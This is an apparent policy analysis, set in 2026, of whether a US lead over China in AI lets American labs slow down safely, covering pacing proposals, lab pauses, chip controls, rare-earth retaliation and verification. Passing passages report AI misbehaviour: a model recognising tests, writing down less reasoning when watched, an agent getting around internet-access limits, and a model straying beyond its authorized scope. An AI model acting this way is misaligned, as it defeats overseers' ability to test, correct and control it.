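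A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and some people who warn about China have done so for years without profiting from it. Critics of the race narrative have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, but it still listed Amodei among those who promoted the idea of a race. The better test is what a company offers to give up. Nvidia and the groups fighting state laws ask for a race with fewer restrictions on themselves. Anthropic asks for limits on chip sales that would hurt its competitors, but since September 2026 it has also asked for laws that would slow its own work.

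## Would the leader use its lead to slow down?

American AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only for weeks or months at a time, often after an accident, and nothing obliges them to do it again. Published estimates suggest that the United States could be more cautious than this without falling behind China. A single company has less room to slow down, because its American rivals are usually only a few months behind. Using the national lead for caution therefore depends on a law that binds all the American companies, and President Trump opposes slowing down.

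### The proposals

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They feared that AI would soon do much of the work of building better AI, and that its abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down (reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

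Amodei's September essay went further. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that newer models were worth studying. He proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators, such as the testing nonprofit METR, the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

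In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. His most specific idea was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a new frontier model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says the company has not reached that point but is handing AI a growing share of the work of developing AI.

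The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a blunter measure, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to use all their compute to answer users. This rule would be easier to check than most because inspectors would only need to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Companies would also still earn money.

### Six weeks and 90 days

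The timing condition, D ≤ L − P + R, gives a rough idea of how much time defenders would lose to these measures. D is the time a defense takes, L the lead, P the leader's pause and R any slowing by the rival. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months, every American lab pauses for six weeks, and China does not slow at all. The remaining five months are ample for fixing a software flaw that takes two months, but no longer enough for a defense that takes five and a half. For hacking skills, where the measured lag was only four months, the pause leaves two and a half months, so even the two-month fix would finish with only two weeks to spare.

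Anthropic, however, delayed its next model without other companies doing the same. If OpenAI reaches the same ability a month after Anthropic would have, the first American model with that ability arrives one month late and the national lead shrinks by one month, even if Anthropic waits longer. The delay also improves safety less than it seems to, because OpenAI, which did not wait, has the ability after that month anyway.

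The waiting period costs less than its length suggests, because nobody stops working. Researchers go on building the next model with the help of the previous one, and lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction *a*, then a wait of W days costs

days lost = W × a ÷ (1 + a)

| Research speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
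|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100 percent | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 400 percent | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The 25 percent row is probably closest to the present. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If three new models a year contributed equally to that doubling, each would add roughly 25 percent. A 90-day wait after each model would then set the developer back 54 days a year. This figure is rough because METR looked at one company and one type of task.

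A US lead of six or seven months could absorb that for a while, and tighter chip controls might restore the lost time. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November rule on rented chips could add about half a year, enough to cover three years of such waits, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. In the bottom row, each wait shortens the lead by more than two months. Research would then be speeding up fivefold with every model. A pause would matter most at that point, but a government worried about China would also be most tempted to cancel it.

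### What would slowing down cost the country?

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October, assumes that slowing is good for safety and asks only whether the US could do it without losing its lead. In his scenario, American labs slow their research but keep selling AI. He thinks this could work because the main American advantage is compute, which the labs would keep during a slowdown. He estimates that a leading American lab, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good.

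Those two numbers fit a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Under that rule, the American lab could give up about 70 percent of its research compute before slowing to the Chinese lab's speed. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be slower.

He also thinks a chip advantage would protect the US if Chinese and American models became equally capable. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). He would use some of it to run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But this would do little for open-source projects, which don't have enough people to deal with the flaws AI has already found.

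Parrack considers several ways his argument could fail, including export controls breaking down and China pooling its compute while the US can't. Pooling is probably the more serious problem in the short run. If four Chinese labs of equal size combined their chips, they would have slightly more compute than the American lab in his comparison, and that lab would have no spare compute to give up.

ChinaTalk's December analysis distinguishes two policies that Parrack's question combines. In one, the government limits research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. In the other, labs keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting inputs would give up a chunk of the American lead but not all of it. Delaying releases would probably preserve the lead and might widen it, since Chinese labs would have fewer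 new models to learn from.

By the earlier rule of thumb, each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead, so halving American research compute would cut the ratio from 16 to 1 to 8 to 1 and shorten the lead by about 3.25 months, half its present length. Giving up 70 percent, as Parrack's figures seem to allow, would leave a lead of less than a month after accounting for distillation. The two estimates differ because Parrack's compares speeds, so a lab that slows to its rival's speed keeps the distance it has already gained, while the rule of thumb assumes that the lead eventually shrinks to whatever the current compute ratio supports. Nobody has good enough data to say which is right, so the leader seems able to halve its compute and stay ahead, but deeper cuts look risky.

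Release delays involve less sacrifice because they let research continue, but that is also their weakness. ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases "isn't pacing", since capabilities keep growing inside the labs. A lab that keeps a powerful model in-house for six more months can use it to build the next one. Delays guard against criminals and copycats but do little about the danger that worries Amodei most. Their benefit also depends on Chinese labs relying heavily on public American models. If the new defenses against distillation work as well as Anthropic thinks, Chinese labs have already lost much of what a delay would take from them.

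The Institute for Progress wants a slowdown only if certain conditions arise. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed this threshold would have to move chips and staff out of that research and into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. The plan is attractive because it has almost no downside unless the danger appears. In the institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose extending the lead over China to buy time, but they admit they aren't sure that the benefits of slowing outweigh the downsides.

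Their plan depends on thresholds that nobody has set yet. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk discussion, Schneider, Lambert and Sun consider Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Lambert, who writes about open models, still prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right about measurement, companies could argue for months about whether they had crossed a threshold, which would be too late at the speeds the institute fears.

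Hal Brands takes a harder line in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He thinks that if the US considers pacing, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China restrains itself in return. In the timing condition, this means making R as large as P, which preserves the whole lead. But this requirement gives Beijing a say over how careful American companies are, and China's refusal to reciprocate would be a strange reason to reject a precaution that the US could take alone and still stay ahead.

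Lighter rules would slow the leader much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that safety regulation would cause too little delay to decide the race. It equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the roughly eleven months that the rule of thumb gives. Even with the lower figure, the estimate is believable for testing and reporting requirements. It is less applicable to a 90-day wait, which nobody was seriously proposing then.

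### What the companies have done

Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic held back its first Claude about six months before ChatGPT appeared, with real commercial consequences. Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June 2026. In October, Amodei wrote that this delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These are the best examples of a company giving up some of its lead to be cautious, but the lead was over other American companies, not over China.

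Anthropic's written promises have weakened over the same period. In 2023 it introduced a policy that sorted models into numbered levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter safeguards at higher levels, and it promised to define level 4 before reaching level 3. It released its first level 3 model in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped the promise from its current policy. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and had defined the abilities that would count as level 4. However, it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

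A larger change followed in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the defensive argument, a lead makes caution possible, and Anthropic wrote the same condition into its rules. American labs are so close together that a company may rarely have such a lead.

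OpenAI had already made a similar change. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

OpenAI nevertheless paused more than once in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

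In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. Cancelling a release is a bigger sacrifice than delaying one. But OpenAI was reacting to failures it could no longer ignore, and a rival with the same problem and no public embarrassment might have carried on.

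Anthropic's November delay was different, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It says the delay let it move more people to security work, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It also adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own new models, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. By the table above, Anthropic loses about three days per model this way.

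Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check the delay. The company had already mentioned it to investors in October, as a business risk in the documents for its stock market listing. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. Its shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise.

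None of this shows that the delay was fake, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because lying to investors carries legal risk. If much of the security work protects models from theft, it may restore some of the lead lost to the delay. But the sacrifice was small, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

### The nearest rival is American

Chip controls don't restrict the American competitors that Amodei has in mind when he calls six weeks a long delay. Suppose controls stretched the US lead over China to two years and left Anthropic two months ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic could safely pause for two months before it lost customers and its best researchers to a competitor, as it could today. The controls would have added over a year to the country's lead, but no company could use that time to be careful.

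Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma: all would be better off if they slowed down together, but each does better by carrying on. The usual remedy is an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, proposed that developers stop together whenever tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause in that case.

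In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to coordinate the pace of their AI development. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they said this was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Altman endorsed Amodei's September plan and agreed to let evaluators into OpenAI, so the two leading labs have at least begun to move together. But companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Companies can also abandon an agreement, and Infocom reports Amodei's view that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised,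 partly to protect trade secrets.

### Could a law do it?

A law would solve the problem among American companies, because if all of them must wait 90 days, none loses its place by waiting. It would also remove OpenAI's reason for relaxing its safeguards to match a careless domestic competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the industry should not be left to police itself, and observes that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is currently winning. That is a good reason for Congress to write them instead. Amodei does ask for more than a company seeking protection would want, since he wants states to be able to exceed the federal rules and companies that obey those rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

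Enforcing a waiting period would be hard because the same experiment can advance both safety and capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, forbids using a new model for research meant to make future models more capable, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A researcher who uses the model to find out why its predecessor cheats on programming tasks is doing safety work, but is also learning how to train a model that programs better. Embedded evaluators could catch flagrant violations if they had enough access, but they would have to rule on many honest disagreements about which work is exempt. A compute rule like the AI Futures Project's would avoid most of these disagreements, but it would also stop useful safety research.

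The politics are harder still. Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, and Infocom reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, quotes David Sacks as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". Amodei starts from almost the same number but concludes that the US has time to be careful. A larger lead would not necessarily settle the disagreement, since Sacks treats each month as worth keeping, and Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that others do too.

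The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections have improved the chances of safety legislation, according to The Business Times. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the president could veto a safety law, and Amodei warned in September that passing laws takes time while AI moves quickly. He has asked Congress for chip controls to widen the lead and for rules that would use some of it to slow down. By early December the chip bills were on their way into the annual defense package, while the rules were still what he called an "early outline".

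## What do chip controls do to cooperation with China?

Chip controls have angered Beijing and contributed to its retaliation, but they have not stopped it from discussing AI risks with Washington. The two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue in September 2026, and President Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety on the day a new US chip rule took effect. But the talks have produced few commitments that either side could check, and neither government is known to have offered chips in return for safety measures.

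### Does a lead help the talks?

Anthropic's *2028* argues that the prospects for "productive engagement" with China on AI safety are best when the US is far ahead, and that a lead is necessary to get favorable terms from authoritarian states. The most likely reason is bargaining power, since a country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal and less hope of winning without one. A leader may also find it easier to get others to copy its safety practices. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

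Critics argue instead that if Washington cuts off chips while asking for safety talks, Chinese officials will conclude that safety is a pretext for holding their country back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, came close to this view after Amodei's September essay. He called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide requires China's help but wants to restrict its chips and models, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

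Global Times quoted two other experts who suspected commercial motives. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain political weight and higher valuations by presenting AI as decisive for national security. Some American investors have voiced the same suspicion. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party and tends to quote people who support the official line, so the experts' comments are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in private.

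Chinese officials complain about the controls but still ask for cooperation. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on November 13 that the two countries should work together on AI, and that he opposed turning too many issues into security questions. Three days later, when asked about an AI declaration that the US had signed with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). Her objection would apply at least as strongly to Amodei's coalition of democracies.

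### The record since 2022

| Date | Controls and retaliation | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad US chip controls | |
| October and November 2023 | US closes the gap for chips with slower connections | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | | Officials meet in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US restricts fast memory, and China bans exports of three metals to the US | |
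| October 2025 | China announces broad rare-earth controls, then both sides suspend some measures | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and a joint Board of Trade follows |
| September 2026 | | First AI session of Trump's second term, then an agreement on a regular dialogue |
| November 2026 | US restricts the renting of chips abroad | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

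The Biden administration held only one meeting with China devoted to AI, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra, who now makes the case for chip controls at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had protested against US restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement. The two presidents reached the nuclear agreement in November 2024, and the US restricted exports of fast memory 16 days later.

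The Trump administration's AI talks with China began as part of its trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led both when they met in New York on September 20, 2026. Bessent said that the US had proposed the dialogue and that the two sides would discuss how to define major AI dangers, including agents nobody can control, according to ETTV America's *美中官員先會面 貝森特:討論設立美中AI對話機制*. Because the same negotiators also handle tariffs and chips, they can link those issues to AI, and an unrelated trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

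During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, so the name does not limit the talks to superintelligence. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

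UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave November 27 as the date of the next session. By early December there was no public confirmation that the two sides had met that day or that either had called off the meeting. The White House might also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on November 19 as meeting its own deadline.

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but no written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control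 of military SI*.

Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance or what counts as human involvement, which could mean a general approving a whole operation once or approving every strike (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the same interview Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, made the defensive-lead argument himself: he argued that American labs must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese AI.

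### What the timeline cannot prove

The timeline seems to count against Anthropic's position. By Epoch AI's measure, China was furthest behind, at 14 months, in May 2024, the month of the unproductive Geneva meeting. The lag was only about six or seven months when the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue in September 2026.

But two meetings are very little evidence, and much else had changed. Trump likes to deal with Xi in person. The models of 2026 could also break into computer networks with little human help, which gave both governments more to worry about. Anthropic could even count this in its favor, because the American lead is why such abilities appeared first in models whose developers reported them.

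The timeline doesn't show that controls prevent cooperation either. In 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks four weeks after the US tightened its chip rules. China has broken off talks in protest before, but over Taiwan. It cancelled climate and military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and it suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. When the US restricted rented chips in November 2026, officers from both countries still met in Shanghai that week to discuss avoiding dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

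Nobody can observe how much Beijing would have agreed to without the controls. It may attend talks but refuse the concessions that matter, which a list of meetings would not show. Controls and talks also affect each other. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump put off tougher chip limits before his trip to Shenzhen and said he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". So if talks go well during a period with few new chip rules, the pause may have helped the talks or resulted from them.

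### Rare earths

China's retaliation is easier to trace than any damage to the talks. The day after the US restricted exports of fast memory to China in December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, all of which have military uses. It then restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers need some of them for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

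In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. It went much further on October 9, ten days after the US extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. China claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as US rules reach foreign-made chips. It also planned to review exports case by case if the materials were meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

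At Busan on October 30, the two sides agreed to suspend the American subsidiary rule and China's October controls for a year. This is the clearest case of export controls being used in bargaining, but Washington used its rule to get relief from China's controls, not a promise about AI safety. The dispute also revealed a weakness in the plan for a lead based on chips. If Beijing can hold up materials that chipmakers and weapons makers need, the US has to consider the risk of losing them before it tightens its own controls.

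The truce runs until January 10, 2027. Washington complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as promised, while China has extended its suspension of some limits until January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The US also warned companies that obeying American export controls could now expose their assets in China to seizure. China's commerce ministry replied on December 1 that its new laws were "defensive", and that American limits on chips and rented computing power were meant to hold back Chinese AI (蕭, in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*), though Washington also describes its own limits as protection.

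### Could Washington trade chips for safety?

A control is useful in bargaining only if the other side wants what it blocks and the government that imposed it is willing to relax it. Let V be the value to Beijing of the chips on offer and C the cost to it of the safety measures Washington wants. Let B be the benefit of those measures to Washington and K the cost of letting the chips go. A deal needs both

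V > C and B > K.

| Possible American offer | Value to Beijing (V) | Cost to Washington (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of H200 chips | Low, since Chinese companies have ordered few | Moderate, and already accepted |
| Sales of Blackwell chips | High | High, because nobody can take back a chip once it is in China |
| Licenses to rent advanced chips abroad | Probably high, since Chinese labs already rent them | Lower, because Washington can end the access |

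Trump suggested in November that the US might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. Waiting would lower both K and V. Renting China access to chips looks like a better offer. The November rule already makes data centers apply for licenses, and officials could approve access for Chinese labs that let outsiders test their models, then withdraw it if the labs stopped. This would shorten the American lead, so it makes sense only if the tests are worth more than the months lost.

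The US has so far relaxed its controls for reasons other than safety. It allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and its published conditions do not require buyers to test the models they train. Washington has not tried to exchange its lead for safety, so Anthropic's claim about leverage has not really been tested.

Advocates of the largest possible lead would be poor negotiators, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions for the removal of a control if Washington never intends to relax it. Congress could make bargaining harder by banning Blackwell sales by law, because the president could no longer offer them. But a law can also strengthen his bargaining position if it lets him waive the ban in return for specific safety measures.

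### Counting chips

Controls might also help to check an agreement, because inspectors can count chips and estimate the largest model that those chips could train.

Suppose the two countries agreed to report any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion rule used for exporting models. An Nvidia H100 running at a third of its top speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A secret run of that size would therefore need about 39,000 of them:

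10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^21) ≈ 39,000 chips

If China had computing power equal to a million H100s, inspectors who lost track of only 4 percent of it would have missed enough for a violation. 80,000 Hours expects two-thirds of China's computing power to come from American chips at the end of 2027. Even if every one of those chips reported its location, the remaining third, equal to about 333,000 H100s, would come from Chinese makers that don't have to report to Washington. That would be enough for eight secret runs at once.

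Tracking American chips cannot verify a limit on the number of chips in China unless China also declares the chips it makes. Using export controls to restrict China's supply can therefore make such a limit harder to verify. A strict ban keeps down the total number of chips in China, but the US can most easily count the chips it sells or hosts. If Huawei makes a chip to replace one that Nvidia was not allowed to sell, American inspectors cannot track it, and such replacements would become more common if Chinese factories expanded.

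Beijing would also have to accept the tracking. It has already complained of security risks in Nvidia's chips, and Congress is now debating a bill to require location checks. Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, criticized the pending China bills on December 3 and asked American politicians to stop assuming that being tough on China is always right, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. A tracking system that only Washington can read looks like surveillance. China would have more reason to accept one that both sides could read and that also covered American data centers, which hold most of the world's AI chips.

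### Would Beijing cheat?

Skeptics doubt that any such deal would hold. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of getting around the controls and China's government of hacking companies and agencies around the world. If that is right, other countries would have little reason to trust China to keep a deal without inspections.

The best precedent supports both sides of the argument. In September 2015, as the US prepared sanctions over Chinese hacking, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye found Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had broken its promise. Pressure produced an agreement and perhaps some temporary restraint, but the agreement had no inspectors and did not last.

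Some agreements would remain useful despite some cheating. If China fails to report an AI accident through the incident channel, the US is no worse off than it would be without a channel, provided it doesn't take silence as proof that no accident has happened. The greater risk is that one side won't answer when the other calls. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency.

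A limit on training is different, because the side that cheats could gain a lasting advantage. Washington would therefore need either good inspections or a lead long enough to last until it detected a violation. If inspectors took three months to detect a secret training run, a two-month lead would be too short, while a six-month lead would leave some room for error. A lead does help cooperation here, as Anthropic claims, but it only has to be longer than the time needed to detect cheating.

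### What a deal would need

Testing is the easiest place to start. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent also wants to discuss testing before release. Each government could impose the same tests on its own companies and publish the results, without letting foreign inspectors in.

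Besides sending officials to meetings, China would need its leading labs to publish tests for dangerous abilities and its government to put in writing what it agreed to in Shenzhen about military AI. For any limit on computing power, it would also have to declare the chips that Huawei and others make.

The US would have to say which safety measures would lead it to relax a particular control. It would also need a common position at home. Bessent complained in November about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting chips, and The Korea Times mentions a report that disagreements inside the administration had slowed a military agreement on preventing accidents. American companies would have to open their labs to checks, since they have the most capable models and have had some of the worst accidents in 2026.

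Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Congress may pass the chip bills that month, and the trade truce that has kept China's broadest rare-earth controls on hold ends less than four weeks after the summit.
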